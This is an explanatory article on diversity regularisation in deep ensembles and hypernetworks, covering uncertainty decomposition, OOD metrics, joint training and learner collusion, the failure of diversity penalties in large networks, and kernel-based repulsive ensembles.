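# Diversity regularisation in deep ensembles and hypernetworks for out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty estimation

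## What ensembles measure, and why their members may agree too much

Diversity regularisation is a group of methods for training several neural networks on the same task so that they compute different functions. People use it mostly to estimate how far they can trust a prediction. An image classifier with ten possible labels returns one of the ten even for a picture of something else, often with high confidence, so its answer alone gives little warning that the picture is unfamiliar. A group of classifiers, called a deep ensemble, provides a second signal, because its members may give different answers on an unfamiliar picture. This signal is useful only if the members compute different functions, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Researchers have therefore tried adding a diversity penalty, a term in the training loss (the quantity that training minimises) that makes the members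 less similar.

### Training an ensemble and averaging its predictions

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed deep ensembles as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which estimate a probability distribution over a network's weights. Networks were already commonly combined to improve accuracy, but the paper used them to estimate uncertainty. The method trains M networks with the same architecture, each from its own random starting weights, on the entire training set, shuffled separately for each network. Each network minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for a classifier is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label. The networks don't interact during training, so all M can be trained in parallel. The paper recommends M = 5 as a default.

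Older ensemble methods often trained each member on a different random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks worse. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and losing the rest had little benefit because neural networks can reach different solutions from different initial weights anyway.

For a new input x, the ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the members' probabilities:

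$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$$

On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the share of images whose top prediction was wrong fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. The first five networks gave most of the improvement, and each additional network requires another full training run.

Deep ensembles are still the usual yardstick. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call them the "de facto gold standard", but add that their advantage narrows once the individual members are well calibrated, and that much of it comes with M times the training compute for M members. Engineers and scientists also use them well outside computer vision. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trains ten networks to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms,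 and *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses an ensemble's spread to measure uncertainty in astronomical classification. Ensembles were less common than Monte Carlo dropout in the 53 papers on heart, brain and muscle signals, nearly all from before 2024, that de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) reviewed in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*. Eight used ensembles and twenty used Monte Carlo dropout, which needs only one training run because it runs a single network many times with random units switched off.

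### Two kinds of uncertainty

More data would reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data themselves. De Jong and colleagues give examples from medicine. If a loose electrode wipes out the underlying signal, neither a better model nor a human expert can recover the diagnosis from that recording, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If a clinic uses a classifier on patients and hardware that differ from those in its training data, the uncertainty is epistemic, and recordings from the new setting would reduce it.

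The boundary depends partly on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is random for a model that tracks only the outcome but close to predictable for one that tracks the die's exact motion.

For classifiers, the usual way to split the two starts from entropy, a measure of how evenly a probability distribution spreads over the labels. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction:

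$$H[\bar p] = -\sum_{c} \bar p_c \ln \bar p_c$$

It rises when the members are individually unsure and also when they are individually sure of different things. Subtracting the members' average entropy leaves the part due to disagreement, the mutual information:

$$MI = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]$$

With natural logarithms, entropy and mutual information are measured in nats. Suppose there are two classes and two members, and one member gives the classes probabilities (0.9, 0.1) while the other gives (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), whose entropy is ln 2, or 0.693. Each member alone has entropy −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both members instead give (0.5, 0.5), the averaged prediction and its entropy are the same, but the mutual information is zero.

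| Member 1 | Member 2 | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The bottom row is dangerous when the input is unfamiliar. Both members return the same confident answer, so both measures are low and the ensemble gives no more warning than a single network would. An ensemble has collapsed when its members compute nearly the same function everywhere, so that their disagreement carries no information.

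In the original deep ensemble experiments, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then tested them on NotMNIST, images of letters in the same format. Predictive entropy on the letters rose as they added members. Because every member was trained by the same procedure, adding more should not change their average entropy, so the increase must come from disagreement between them. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

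Mutual information is an imperfect measure of epistemic uncertainty. With M members, it cannot exceed ln M, however unusual the input. De Jong and colleagues go further and argue that current methods cannot adequately separate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in classification, because the two estimates tend to rise and fall together across inputs. A high value is better read as a sign that the members disagree on an input than as a measurement of missing knowledge.

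### Test data and scores

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data. How hard it is to detect depends on how different the source is. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, a common near-OOD test is CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of the same size from a hundred other classes. A common far-OOD test is SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. There is no sharp line between near and far, but a method that reliably flags house numbers may still miss an unfamiliar animal.

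Papers usually report detection results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if an ensemble trained on MNIST gives two NotMNIST letters scores of 0.6 and 0.3 and two MNIST digits scores of 0.1 and 0.4, the letter scores higher in three of the four letter–digit pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all would leave it unchanged.

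Expected calibration error (ECE) concerns the size of the stated probabilities. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$ECE = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

If a bin holds 100 predictions with an average confidence of 0.9 and 80 of them are right, its gap is 0.1. ECE therefore depends on how the bins are chosen. Researchers often compute it on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and again on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same images with noise, blur and other corruptions. ECE is not meaningful on SVHN, where none of the CIFAR-10 labels is correct.

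A penalty that makes members disagree on unfamiliar inputs may raise AUROC. But if the members also start to disagree on familiar inputs, the averaged prediction becomes less confident than its accuracy warrants, and ECE gets worse.

### Sampling members from a hypernetwork

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network, called the target network. Given a random noise vector z, it produces weights θ = h(z), and each new z gives a new ensemble member. An ordinary ensemble has a fixed number of members, each trained separately. *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA* (Smerkous, Bai and Li, 2024) points out that a hypernetwork can generate any number of members after one training run. In principle, it can also represent a continuous range of plausible networks, where an ensemble holds five or ten. The paper warns,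 however, that a hypernetwork collapses easily, meaning that the weights it generates may encode the same function whatever the noise.

### Where the differences between members come from

The loss of an ordinary deep ensemble is a sum over members and training examples. No term compares members or evaluates them outside the training data, so the loss does not depend on whether they agree on other inputs. According to D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, diversity then depends on the random starting weights, the noise from estimating each gradient on a small random batch of examples, and the number of different solutions that training can reach.

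In practice, random starts alone produce quite diverse functions. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts with networks derived from a single training run. It measured how much their predictions disagreed on SVHN using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mutual information defined above up to a constant factor. The divergence was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.153 for snapshots from along one run, and 0.034 for networks made by adding a simple form of Gaussian noise around one trained solution. Starting weights contributed more to this diversity than the shuffling of the data. When both were identical and the hardware was deterministic, the runs learned the same function.

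So different starts do produce different functions, but not as different as they could be. Fort and colleagues worked out how often two classifiers would disagree if their predictions were as unrelated as their accuracies allow. With accuracies a and b and C classes, the fraction is

$$a(1-b) + b(1-a) + (1-a)(1-b)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

For two ten-class networks that are each right 90% of the time, this limit is about 19% of images. Their independently trained networks stayed below the corresponding limit. The comparison used familiar test images, where any disagreement means that at least one member is wrong. It therefore shows that the members could be more diverse, but not that more diversity would help on unfamiliar inputs.

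The evidence that ordinary ensembles collapse as networks grow is less clear than some papers on diversity suggest. D'Angelo and Fortuin cite work by Geiger and colleagues in which the test error of an ensemble approaches that of a single network as the number of parameters goes to infinity. Their explanation is that training can get stuck in a separate local minimum only if the loss curves upwards in every direction, which becomes less likely as the number of hidden units grows. But this result concerns the limit of infinite size. At ordinary sizes, Fort and colleagues found that independent runs had a larger advantage over sampling around one solution when problems were harder and networks more powerful.

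The evidence for collapse is stronger where members share most of their weights. BatchEnsemble uses fewer parameters than a full ensemble because its members share one weight matrix per layer, and each member makes only a small multiplicative adjustment to it. Gillis and Trappenberg report a 2026 finding by Zamyatin and colleagues that these members compute almost identical functions and detect OOD inputs poorly.

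Independent starts also do not account for some sources of error. Haußmann and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into variation between training runs, variation due to which data were available, wrong modelling assumptions, and use outside the domain of the training data. A standard deep ensemble varies only the training run. Its members share the same data and architecture, so a false pattern in the data or an assumption built into the architecture can lead them all to the same wrong answer.

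Comparing weights can also mislead anyone checking that ensemble members differ, because two networks can have very different weights and compute the same function. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute f(x) = a₁σ(w₁x) + a₂σ(w₂x), where σ is any fixed nonlinear function. If one copy has w = (3, −1) and a = (2, 5), and another has w = (−1, 3) and a = (5, 2), both give the same output for every x, because the second only lists the hidden units in the other order and addition does not depend on order. Yet the two copies are about 7.1 apart in weight space. A layer with ten hidden units has 3,628,800 such orderings. The same holds in convolutional networks for channels, the separate feature maps that a layer produces. Smerkous and colleagues note that permuting channels, and rearranging the next layer's weights to match, changes the parameters and the order of the internal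 activations but not the function.

D'Angelo and Fortuin warn that this gives a false sense of diversity. Fort and colleagues found that the weight vectors from independent runs were nearly orthogonal, but their evidence for diversity came from comparing the runs' predictions, since the angles alone would have proved little. For the same reason, a penalty that only drives weights apart could in principle be satisfied by copies of one network with the hidden units reordered, which all make the same predictions, and some later methods compare the members' outputs instead. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles, they had already suggested that explicitly de-correlating the networks' predictions might make the ensemble more diverse and improve it further.

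## Rewarding disagreement on the training data

The most direct way to act on that suggestion is to compare the members' predictions on each training example and lower the loss when they differ. An ensemble's error already contains a term for how much its members' predictions differ. Researchers identified this term in the 1990s while studying regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a label.

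### The disagreement term in an ensemble's error

Suppose M members predict f₁, …, f_M for a target y, and the ensemble predicts their mean, f̄. A member's error is its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the target:

$$f_j - y = (f_j - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(f_j - y)^2 = (f_j - \bar f)^2 + (\bar f - y)^2 + 2(f_j - \bar f)(\bar f - y)$$

Averaging over the members removes the last term, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives the ambiguity decomposition, which Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in the mid-1990s:

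$$\underbrace{(\bar f - y)^2}_{\text{ensemble error}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}(f_j - y)^2}_{\text{average member error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}(f_j - \bar f)^2}_{\text{spread}}$$

If the target is 3 and two members predict 2 and 4, each has a squared error of 1, so the average member error is 1. The predictions' mean is 3 and each is 1 away from it, so the spread is also 1 and the ensemble error is 1 − 1 = 0. Since the spread is never negative, the ensemble's squared error can't exceed the members' average. The spread does not depend on the target, as *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) points out, so one can compute it for an unlabelled input.

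Negative correlation learning, which Yong Liu and Xin Yao described in 1999, arrives at almost the same term by a different route. It trains each member on its own error plus a penalty for making errors that correlate with the other members' errors. In its usual form, the penalty for member i is

$$(f_i - \bar f)\sum_{j \neq i}(f_j - \bar f)$$

The deviations sum to zero, so the sum over the other members equals −(f_i − f̄), and the penalty equals −(f_i − f̄)². Minimising the penalty therefore increases the member's contribution to the spread. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) credit Gavin Brown and colleagues with showing in 2005 that the two approaches are equivalent up to a scaling factor.

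For other losses, one can define diversity as the same difference, average member loss minus ensemble loss. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (Narayanan, 2013) showed that this difference approximately measures spread for any twice-differentiable loss. Jeffares and colleagues give an exact version, in which the loss's second derivative weights each member's squared distance from the mean. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) adds diversity to the bias-variance decomposition as a term that reduces the ensemble's expected error.

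For a classifier that averages probabilities and trains on the negative log-likelihood, the difference is

$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}\ln\frac{\bar p(y)}{p_j(y)}$$

where p_j(y) is the probability that member j gives to the correct label. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, call it the Jensen gap. If two members give the correct label 0.9 and 0.1, their average loss is 1.204, the ensemble's loss is 0.693, and D is 0.511.

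Unlike the spread in regression, D depends on the label and ignores disagreement about wrong answers. Suppose two members both give the correct label a probability of 0.2, and each puts the other 0.8 on a different wrong label. Then D is zero, although their mutual information is 0.55 nats. Rewarding D therefore differs from rewarding mutual information, which people usually read as epistemic uncertainty.

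A single coefficient, β, sets the size of the reward:

$$L_\beta = \text{average member loss} - \beta D = (1-\beta)\,\text{average member loss} + \beta\,\text{ensemble loss}$$

With β = 0, this is the ordinary deep ensemble, whose members train independently. With β = 1, the average member loss drops out and the members train jointly, as if they were one large network whose output is an average. In practice, joint training does worse, even though it directly optimises the averaged prediction by which people judge an ensemble.

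### Learner collusion

The two members that predicted 2 and 4 for a target of 3 would predict −8 and 14 if the first moved down by 10 and the second moved up by 10.

| Predictions | Average member error | Spread | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −8 and 14 | 121 | 121 | 0 |

Both members are now useless alone, but the spread has grown by exactly as much as the average error, and the ensemble error is still zero. More generally, if the members predict 3 − c and 3 + c, the loss is (1 − β)c². For any β below 1, the loss is lowest when c is zero, so training pulls the members back together. At β = 1, the loss is zero for every c, so members can move away from the target without penalty. For β above 1, the loss falls without limit as c grows. Jeffares and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs for β above 1 with any loss that can grow without bound, including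 the usual loss for classifiers, so β should be at most 1.

They call it "learner collusion" when the members drift apart in this way. Gradient descent finds offsets that cancel in the average, and these count as diversity even if the members have learned the same thing apart from the offsets.

To look for collusion, Jeffares and colleagues trained ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks on four tabular regression datasets, raising β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Diversity on the test data stayed fairly low for most values of β, then rose sharply as β approached 1, often far above the ensemble's squared error. They then subtracted from each member's predictions its average difference from the ensemble's predictions. These average differences sum to zero across members, so subtracting them leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged. At β = 1, the subtraction typically removed about half of the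 diversity.

They also deleted 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random after training. In the example above, deleting the member that predicts −8 leaves a prediction of 14 and an error of 121. Deletion should raise the error much less if each member is accurate on its own. The deletions had little effect on the test error at most values of β but raised it sharply when β was near 1.

In an ImageNet comparison across eight architectures, independently trained ensembles always had higher top-1 accuracy (the share of images whose highest-scoring label is correct) than jointly trained ones, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. The ensembles had three to ten members, and the training settings were tuned for each model.

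| Members | Trained independently | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × ResNet-18 | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| 3 × ResNet-34 | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| 3 × DenseNet | 70.62% | 60.81% |
| 5 × SqueezeNet | 56.25% | 42.69% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, joint training also left a larger gap between training loss and test loss, a sign of overfitting. But the damage typically appeared only as β approached 1. With a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10, test loss was lowest at an intermediate β. So the results are strong evidence against full joint training, but much weaker evidence against a modest reward for diversity.

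The experiments also give stronger evidence that collusion occurs than that it causes the loss of accuracy. A constant offset that cancels on the training data also cancels on every new input, as long as the ensemble keeps all its members. The harm must therefore come from something else, such as offsets that vary from input to input, or members that have little diversity apart from the offsets. The experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities. On one of the four regression datasets, the excessive diversity hardly affected the test error.

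Jeffares and colleagues tried to remedy this by leaving out a random subset of members at each training step, so that no member's training could depend on particular other members. Diversity fell, as they had hoped. But each member was trained on only part of the data, as in older resampling methods, and the members became weaker on average, which cancelled the benefit.

### Other explanations for the failure of joint training

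Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, argue that joint training can go wrong earlier, while the networks are still fitting the training data. When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, an example's weight in a member's update is that member's share of the total probability that all members give to the correct label. If one of two members gives that label 0.9 and the other gives it 0.01, the second member's share is 0.01/0.91, or about 1%, so the member with the larger error gets almost no correction. Lin and colleagues call this responsibility starvation. In independent training, the example would have equal weight for both members.

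They tested it on language models by jointly training ensembles of eight low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model). With Llama 3.2-3B as the frozen model, one of the eight members had a share below 1% on 75% of the test questions in HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. With Qwen3-4B, pure joint training gave a higher ensemble loss than any of the five other settings they tried, even on the training data. Collusion alone does not explain this, because offsets that cancel do not change the training loss. Putting 10% of the weight back on the members' individual losses (β = 0.9) lowered the ensemble loss on held-out data for all four language models in the study.

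Starvation can't be the whole explanation either, because it depends on averaging probabilities. If an ensemble averages the members' raw scores before turning them into probabilities, or averages their numerical predictions in regression, every member gets the same signal from the ensemble loss and none of them starves. Jeffares and colleagues found that joint training also did badly with averaged scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and they found collusion itself in regression. The two faults probably coexist, with their relative importance depending on how the ensemble combines outputs and how good the members are at the start. Lin and colleagues report that starvation was milder in more capable language models.

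In *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) report a case where a joint loss works well. They trained a network to identify speech sounds from magnetic recordings of the brain, which are so noisy that identifying a sound takes many recordings of it. Averaging the network's raw scores across a group of recordings before computing the loss was the best of six methods in six of seven settings. With groups of 100 recordings and 39 possible sounds, it reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 64.1%. Training on single recordings and averaging the predictions afterwards, which is closer to how a deep ensemble works, reached 11.3%. In the seventh setting, where the participant imagined digits instead of listening to speech, averaging afterwards did better, reaching 52.6% compared with 41.8% for the joint loss.

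Özdogan and colleagues use this result to dispute the collusion explanation. They point out that if members move apart while the ensemble's prediction stays fixed, the average member loss must rise by as much as the diversity, so the joint loss does not change. This matches the table above, where both terms rise by 120. But members can drift without lowering the joint loss, as long as drifting does not raise it. Their system also has only one network, which processes every recording with the same weights, so a constant offset would shift all the recordings in the same direction and could not cancel. The experiment shows that a joint loss can work, but it is weak evidence about separate networks, each of which can acquire its own offset.

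### Small networks gain and large ones lose

Abe and colleagues varied the reward for disagreement gradually, rather than only comparing independent with joint training, and also reversed its sign to push members together. They trained 574 classification ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, with four members each, or three on ImageNet. The small networks were ResNet-8 and LeNet. The large ones included ResNet-18, VGG-11, WideResNet 28-10 and DenseNet, all of which are small by 2026 standards.

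They used four measures of diversity. Two of them, the Jensen gap and the variance of the probabilities that members give to the correct label, ignore how members divide the remaining probability among the other labels. The third compared each member's full prediction with the average prediction of the other members. The fourth was the mutual information from the previous section, computed on training images. In the table, an ensemble counts as better or worse if its performance was more than two standard errors from that of ordinary ensembles.

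| Networks | Training term | Worse | No clear change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Encourages diversity | 12 | 7 | 66 |
| Large | Encourages diversity | 82 | 38 | 14 |
| Small | Discourages diversity | 46 | 33 | 3 |
| Large | Discourages diversity | 40 | 78 | 37 |

Rewarding disagreement improved about three-quarters of the ensembles of small networks. (The counts in the table come to 78%, while the paper's main text gives 73% of 86.) Of the ensembles of large networks, 61% got worse and only 10% improved. Training large networks to agree was usually harmless and sometimes helpful, the opposite of what older work on ensembles would suggest.

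In large networks, rewarding disagreement tended to do harm whichever measure was used, though the size of the effect varied. Rewarding variance harmed 25 of 35 ensembles of large networks. Rewarding mutual information had the mildest effect, harming 17 of 34 and helping 7. In small networks, rewarding disagreement generally helped, and rewarding variance improved all 20 ensembles. The exception was comparing each member with the average of the others, which harmed 11 of 23 ensembles of small networks and helped 10.

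On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18s reached 71.49% accuracy with ordinary training. Rewarding the Jensen gap reduced this to 71.10% at β = 0.5 and 70.16% at β = 0.9. These are single comparisons without error bars, because repeating them would have taken too much computing time. They fit the ImageNet results from Jeffares and colleagues, whose ensemble of five ResNet-18s lost more than five points of accuracy at β = 1. In both papers, a moderate reward lowers accuracy only slightly, and the steep drop comes at the upper end of the β range.

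### Why confident, correct predictions bear the cost

Abe and colleagues trace the difference between small and large networks to the fact that a probability cannot exceed 1, a limit that regression does not have. If two members each give the correct label 0.5, they can move to 0.3 and 0.7 without changing their average, and so without changing the ensemble's loss. When members are already confident and correct, their probabilities have little room to rise, so any substantial disagreement makes the averaged prediction worse. For example, if both give the correct label 0.98 and one falls to 0.60, the other can rise to 1 at most. The average is then at most 0.80, and the ensemble's loss on that example rises from 0.02 to at least 0.22.

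Large networks make many such predictions. In an ensemble of ResNet-50s on ImageNet, about 55% of the predictions had a confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those were correct. Small networks are unsure or wrong more often, so they can disagree with each other on more inputs without harming the ensemble's performance.

A penalty that affected only the mistakes would avoid the problem, but it would require knowing in advance which predictions are mistakes. When Abe and colleagues examined the test images on which their diversity-trained ensembles disagreed most, they found that an ordinary ensemble had classified the majority correctly. This was true of both small and large networks, so the difference between them seems to depend on how much accuracy each kind can lose.

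If the ceiling on probabilities is why encouraging diversity does harm, regression ensembles of any size should avoid that harm, because one member's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues tested this by training large image networks with squared error instead of the usual classification loss. Encouraging diversity improved 12 of 16 ensembles. This result is compatible with the collusion that Jeffares and colleagues found in regression. Members that can err in opposite directions can disagree moderately with little harm, but they can also drift apart once β reaches 1.

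A second test gave a less clear result. Label smoothing changes the training labels to make networks less confident, so it should reduce the harm. It did, but accuracy still fell as diversity increased, so the explanation probably accounts for much of the effect but not all of it. It also does not explain why pushing members together sometimes helps. Abe and colleagues suggest that this may reduce the variation between training runs, as making a network larger does, but they did not test the idea.

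The change from gain to loss is gradual. Abe and colleagues trained plain networks of four sizes on a tabular dataset of forest types. The smallest gained at every reward strength, while the largest always lost. The second largest gained from a mild reward but lost from a strong one, so a reward strength tuned on one network may be wrong for a bigger one.

### Diverse members or better members

A training penalty makes members more diverse but less accurate individually. Combining different architectures also produces diverse members and need not weaken any of them. In a second study, Abe and colleagues used 304 independently trained networks, 206 on CIFAR-10 and 98 on ImageNet. They built 1,050 mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, each from members of similar quality, and compared them with 25 ensembles whose members shared one architecture.

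Among ensembles with equally good members, the mixed ones generally had a slightly lower loss, but the quality of the members had a much larger effect. The best ensembles consisted of the best individual networks, which made very similar predictions, and the most diverse ensembles consisted of weak networks. Someone choosing from a collection of trained networks would usually do better to take the strongest ones than to look for a set that disagrees.

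Older ensembles behave differently. With random forests, which average many decision trees, the best forest was also the most diverse one. Abe and colleagues found both patterns in a single family of networks by varying the width of a ResNet from a sixteenth of its normal size to four times that size. The ensembles kept improving as the networks widened. At first their diversity rose as well, but beyond a certain width it fell, and all further improvement came from better members. (Whether an ensemble is worth its cost compared with one larger network is a separate question.)

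### Accuracy and outlier detection

These findings apply to penalties on the members' predictions for training examples. Abe and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that separate members by their weights, internal features or gradients. Such methods may also weaken the individual members, but the argument about confident predictions does not directly apply to them, because two networks can differ in their weights or features and still make the same confident prediction for a training image.

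Both papers are also mainly about accuracy and loss. Jeffares and colleagues did not test their ensembles on OOD data. They used SVHN, a set of house-number images that often serves as a far-OOD test, but only as a separate training task. Abe and colleagues tested their diversity-trained ensembles on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the CIFAR-10 classes, and found the same pattern in accuracy as on the original test set. For the mixed ensembles, they measured the loss on CINIC-10, which contains images of the CIFAR-10 classes from other sources, and on ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted ImageNet photographs. Every image in these sets belongs to a class the network could have predicted, so these tests do not measure how well the ensembles detect images from unknown classes.

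A method can classify familiar images less accurately and still detect unfamiliar ones better. Suppose an ordinary ensemble gives two familiar images uncertainty scores of 0.01 and 0.03, and two unfamiliar ones 0.02 and 0.04, for an AUROC of 0.75. If a diversity penalty raises the familiar scores to 0.10 and 0.15 and the unfamiliar ones to 0.30 and 0.40, the AUROC rises to 1, even though the members now disagree more on familiar images, which may well reduce accuracy. If the familiar scores had risen more than the unfamiliar ones, detection would have got worse. Accuracy and loss on the familiar classes don't show whether detection has improved or worsened.

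The evidence on calibration is more direct. Abe and colleagues report that encouraging diversity increased both ECE and the loss for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A penalty on training examples carries this risk because it makes members disagree on familiar inputs, and it does not directly control how much they disagree elsewhere. In their review of earlier methods, Abe and colleagues found significant gains only for small networks or for methods that used data beyond the ordinary training set. One of the methods that used additional data applies its penalty away from the labelled training data, and it improved the detection of novel inputs.

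## Repelling members by their weights or by their outputs

The rewards for disagreement in the previous section have a coefficient that must be tuned for each network. Bayesian statistics offers a principle for deciding how different the members should be. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what one assumes about a network's weights before training. The posterior also takes the training data into account, so it gives the most probability to weights that fit the data and are plausible under the prior. Members sampled at random from the posterior would differ as much as the data allow. D'Angelo and Fortuin's repulsive deep ensembles add a term to each member's update that should, in theory, produce such samples.

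### From the ordinary update to the repulsive one

Let w_i be the weights of member i, D the training data and p(w | D) the posterior. An ordinary ensemble moves each member uphill on the logarithm of the posterior, in steps of size ε:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \epsilon\,\phi(w_i), \qquad \phi(w_i) = \nabla \ln p(w_i \mid D)$$

With a Gaussian prior, gradient ascent on the log posterior is the same as gradient descent on the loss with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Each member follows the gradient until it reaches a peak of the posterior, and two members that reach the same peak end up with the same weights.

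To keep members apart, D'Angelo and Fortuin use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two members are. Their usual choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$k(w_i, w_j) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|w_i - w_j\|^2}{h}\right)$$

It equals 1 for identical weights and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth, h, sets how quickly it falls. Moving a member against the kernel's gradient makes it less similar to the others, so subtracting any positive multiple of that gradient creates repulsion. D'Angelo and Fortuin choose the multiple by dividing by the sum of the kernel values:

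$$\phi(w_i) = \nabla \ln p(w_i \mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i, w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i, w_j)}$$

To see where this form comes from, imagine infinitely many members, spread over the space of weights with density ρ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far ρ is from the posterior, and it is zero only when the two match. A Wasserstein gradient flow lowers the divergence along the steepest path, where the length of a path depends on how far probability has to move. On this path, each member moves with velocity

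$$\nabla \ln p(w \mid D) - \nabla \ln \rho(w)$$

The posterior's gradient pulls members towards weights that fit the data, while the gradient of the members' density ρ pushes them out of crowded regions. The two effects cancel everywhere once ρ equals the posterior, and the members stop moving.

A finite ensemble provides only n points and no formula for ρ. Kernel density estimation approximates ρ by placing a smooth bump on each member and averaging the bumps. The gradient of that estimate's logarithm is the fraction in the update above. D'Angelo and Fortuin also tried two more elaborate estimators of this gradient, one based on Stein's identity and the other on the kernel matrix's eigenvectors. Both reproduced a two-dimensional Gaussian almost perfectly.

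### How SVGD differs

The idea of repelling members with a kernel comes from Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which Qiang Liu and Dilin Wang introduced in 2016. Its update is

$$\phi(w_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \Bigl[k(w_j, w_i)\,\nabla_{w_j} \ln p(w_j \mid D) + \nabla_{w_j} k(w_j, w_i)\Bigr]$$

In SVGD, the kernel's gradient again pushes members apart. Each member also follows an average of all the members' posterior gradients, in which members with weights similar to its own count for more. This can help when the members occupy one smooth region, because they share information about where the probability is high. It is riskier when the posterior has many separate peaks, because a gradient computed on one peak gives little information about the way up another. In a repulsive deep ensemble, each member follows only its own posterior gradient, as in ordinary training.

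In a companion study, *On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles*, D'Angelo, Fortuin and Wenzel (2021) show that the plain deep ensemble is a special case of SVGD in which the kernel equals n when the two members are the same and zero otherwise. This kernel removes both the averaging and the repulsion.

### Where the push fades

In one dimension, the RBF kernel's gradient has size (2d/h)exp(−d²/h) at distance d. The table gives this size for h = 1, along with the repulsion in the normalised update for a two-member ensemble.

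| Distance | Kernel gradient | Normalised push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |

The weak push between members at distance 3 does no harm if members that far apart are already different enough. The weak push at distance 0.01 is more of a problem, because members that almost coincide need separating most. Dividing by the sum of kernel values doesn't help, since that sum includes each member's similarity to itself, which is always 1. HE-CKA, a penalty on internal features that Smerkous and colleagues proposed, grows steeply when members almost coincide.

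The bandwidth matters as much as the distance, so D'Angelo and Fortuin recompute it during training with the median heuristic. In Liu and Wang's version, h = m²/ln n, where m is the median distance between pairs of members. The kernel then equals 1/n at the median distance, so the other members' kernel values sum to about 1, which is a member's kernel value with itself. For two members, the heuristic raises the kernel's gradient from 0.02 to about 69 at distance 0.01, and from 0.0007 to 0.23 at distance 3. D'Angelo and Fortuin report that the adaptive bandwidth worked better than a tuned constant.

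The median heuristic gives all pairs the same bandwidth. If two of twenty members are 0.01 apart while the median distance is 1, the kernel's gradient between them is only about 0.06. The heuristic is therefore much better at preventing the whole ensemble from collapsing than at preventing two members from merging.

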